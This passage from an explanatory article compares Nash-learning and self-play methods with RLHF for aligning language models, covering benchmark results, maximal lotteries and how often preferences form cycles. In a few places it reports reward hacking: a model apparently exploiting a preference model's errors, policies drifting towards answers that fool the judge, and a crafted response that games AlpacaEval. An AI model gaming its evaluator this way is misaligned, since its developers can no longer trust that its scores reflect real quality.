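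The blend prevents the circling that naive self-play shows in the disc game. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. In fictitious play, only the average of past policies is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and storing many past language models to compute that average takes a lot of memory.

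A prompt has too many possible answers to list, so the practical version samples one answer from the current model and one from a blend of the current and reference models. The preference model compares them, and the training step makes the first answer more likely if it tends to win. A number β sets the reference model's share of the blend. At 0, training is pure self-play, and at 1, the second answer always comes from the reference model.

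Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of trained models. The table shows win rates for some of them:

| Training method | Against the starting model | Against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
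| β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Only the starting model as opponent (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The last model trained only to beat the starting model, but beat it less often than the others did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors on that one opponent. The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the study, so it was the clear winner and no mixture of models was needed. This result doesn't prove that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned judges and the researchers didn't tune them thoroughly. They say that proving this wasn't their aim.

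The policy with the highest average reward can lose head-to-head to another policy, even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose a constraint makes the policy choose the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that uses only those two averages 0.73, while one that always gives the third scores 0.69. But the third answer beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. Poker's bankroll and runoff rules gave different results for a similar reason, since the bankroll rule counts the size of a win and the runoff rule mostly doesn't.

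### Self-play preference optimisation

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the game is symmetric, so one player can train against itself. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), compares each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, and the reward is the share that the new attempt beats. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then improve the policy. Language models receive different prompts, so for them the method has to compare several answers to the same prompt instead of using the queue.

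An answer's reward falls as the answers that beat it become more common. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies during training approaches the equilibrium, as the average over an orbit did in the disc game.

They tested SPO mainly on simulated control tasks, not on language models. With three options and three groups of raters in various proportions, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training on a fitted reward always ended up choosing one option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface. The rule for comparing two attempts made each final position lose to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so the directions formed a cycle. During training, the robot's final positions went round in full circles. Averaged over training, this matches the equilibrium, but a copy saved at one moment would presumably favour some direction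 and lose to the next slice.

SPO also did well on tasks with a genuine reward, often learning at least as fast as a method that kept refitting its reward model. But it did noticeably worse on some tasks when the researchers flipped some of the judgements at random. Fitting a reward model averages out such errors, and SPO has no equivalent step.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly keep the game and change how they approach its equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a simple form of self-play, finds a possible source of instability, and proposes a steadier version called Nash Prox. It proves that the final policy converges with high probability and then applies the method to language models. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) needs no further training of the language model. It samples N answers to a prompt, estimates how each pair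 would compare, solves the resulting matrix game by linear programming, and draws the final answer using the equilibrium probabilities.

Practical versions of Nash learning can differ considerably from the theory. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of a 2024 method called Direct Nash Optimization. This version samples several answers to a prompt, adds one from a stronger model, and has an annotator model rate each answer separately. It then applies the DPO update to pairs with a large enough gap in ratings. Because each answer gets its own rating, the resulting preferences for a prompt cannot form a cycle. The method also keeps a single model, whereas the theory needs a mixture of all the models produced during training. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees.

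In runs from 2024, three rounds of this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval from 31.7% to 45.3%. But GPT-4o also served as annotator and judge and supplied the stronger answers, and each figure comes from a single run. Removing GPT-4o's answers from the candidates lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes.

Benchmark results show no clear advantage from the equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues cite a corrected win rate of 42.6% for INPO, a Nash method, and 44.7% for SimPO, which keeps the assumption of a single score. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the two methods started from different versions of Llama 3 8B.

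### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had studied the same solution, called a maximal lottery, since the 1960s. Let M be the matrix whose entry for answers a and b is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over the answers that no other set beats on average, which makes it an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with payoff matrix M. If one answer beats every other by majority, it is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

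*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning produces maximal lotteries if raters with no preference choose at random. The paper contrasts this with standard RLHF, which in effect runs a Borda count, where each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it.

In their example, five people choose a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue wins three to two.

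This example contains no cycle, so the case for Nash learning doesn't rest on cycles alone. It also shows again that the scores depend on the data. By the theorem about average win rates, red gets the higher reward only if green makes up more than a fifth of the colours offered for comparison. A developer who offered green less often than that would train the model to say blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the difference on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each test:

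| Simulated preferences | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Blue | Blue |
| All three colours | Red | Blue |
| A three-way cycle | Always green | About a third each |

These tests are close to the simplest possible, with one prompt and one-word answers. They show that training can reach the predicted solutions in a real language model, but not that people would like the result.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that the equilibrium still picks the Condorcet winner even if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as each majority points the right way and identical answers tie.

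### How often preferences cycle

If majorities rarely cycle, the equilibrium will usually be a single answer and the argument about mixtures hardly matters.

The strongest claim that cycles are common is theoretical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that, with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle quickly approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance that some answer beats all the others shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

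Both probabilities assume that each person's ranking is drawn at random, although some rankings may be more likely than others. Real rankings are much more alike. If most people rank factual errors and rude replies at the bottom, a large share of the possible cycles disappears.

Data on other kinds of preference mostly show few cycles. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which voters rated up to nine parties or candidates. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in all but one of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru's 2011 election, also had a winner once they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented voters.

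Cycles are less likely in political elections because many people's rankings follow a left-right scale, and rankings that follow such a scale don't produce cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including sports results, and treats each set as an election. It found an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of all its elections but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. Another 28% of the city elections had a winner if ties counted, which leaves about a third with none. People can value an answer for several different qualities, just as they can value a city for its climate, cost or culture.

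The task closest to rating answers is probably judging search results. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) asked people which of two documents better matched a query and combined their judgements. Among sets of three documents, 96% were transitive when people had to choose, but only 75% were when they could call a tie. The intransitive sets in the second case needn't be cycles, because someone may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, and still prefer A to C.

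These figures suggest that cycles among clearly different answers are uncommon but not negligible, and that they may be more common among answers of similar quality. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models as judges.

Some developers treat cycles as errors to clean up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and directs more labelling effort at clusters of inconsistent comparisons. This makes sense when the inconsistency comes from careless labels. More labelling can't help with the three groups of raters, who would give the same answers every time.

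### Mixing answers that people dislike

The equilibrium for the three groups gives every rater their least favourite answer a third of the time. Swamy and colleagues defend such mixtures by arguing that they leave no large group consistently unhappy. Munos and colleagues think the mixtures better reflect diverse preferences.

Whether a mixture is a good compromise depends on how much people dislike the answers, and comparisons don't record that. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, that everybody ranks third out of four. A, B and C each beat D two to one, so the equilibrium never uses it. But if every rater values the four ranks at 2, 1, 0 and −10, the mixture is worth −2.3 on average to each of them and D is worth 0, so they would all be better off with D.

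Going back to the reward model wouldn't help, because D loses every comparison and the reward model would also score it lowest. If everybody ranked D second, it would beat the other three and the equilibrium would always choose it. The method can find a compromise that majorities prefer to each alternative, but not one whose only merit is that nobody hates it.

The mixture also doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. If the three groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of raters, the equilibrium is 60% A, 10% B and 30% C. Group 2 therefore gets its favourite answer, B, only 10% of the time, despite making up 35% of raters.

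### Raters, prompts and the reference policy

The minimax objective removes the need to choose an opposing policy, but developers still choose the raters and prompts that define the game. In the last example, all three majorities favor the same answers as they did with equal groups, but the probabilities are very different. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) demonstrates this sensitivity for rankings of language models, using two groups of users with different primary languages. One model wins outright in one group, while the lottery mixes all three models in the other. The paper proposes a lottery with the best guarantee across a range of plausible user populations, which helps, but someone has to decide which populations are plausible.

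The penalty for leaving the reference policy also changes the objective. Suppose the three groups are equal again, and the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Solving the penalised game gives:

| Penalty strength τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.008 | 34% | 30% | 36% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% | 59% |

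With the stronger penalty, a policy that always answers C wins 59% of the time, so it is no longer guaranteed that no rival wins more than half. Munos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.008 for their summaries, which seems harmless in this example. But the reference policy's probabilities for two long answers can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the same penalty could have a much larger effect in a real language model.

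The penalty is worth keeping because the preference model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. RLHF has the same penalty and may be harmed more by it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which the reference policy almost never gives one of three answers and splits its probability evenly between the other two. The limit on how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy lets it always give either common answer, but not the rare one. The paper proves that RLHF can produce very bad results in such cases, and proves a much better worst-case guarantee for Nash learning.

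Without a strong penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that fool the preference model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that Nash methods optimise against a fixed preference model, which remains vulnerable under strong optimisation. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case from AlpacaEval, where a program that gave the same crafted response to every prompt reached a corrected win rate of 86.5%. A game that used AlpacaEval's judge as its preference model would reward that response.
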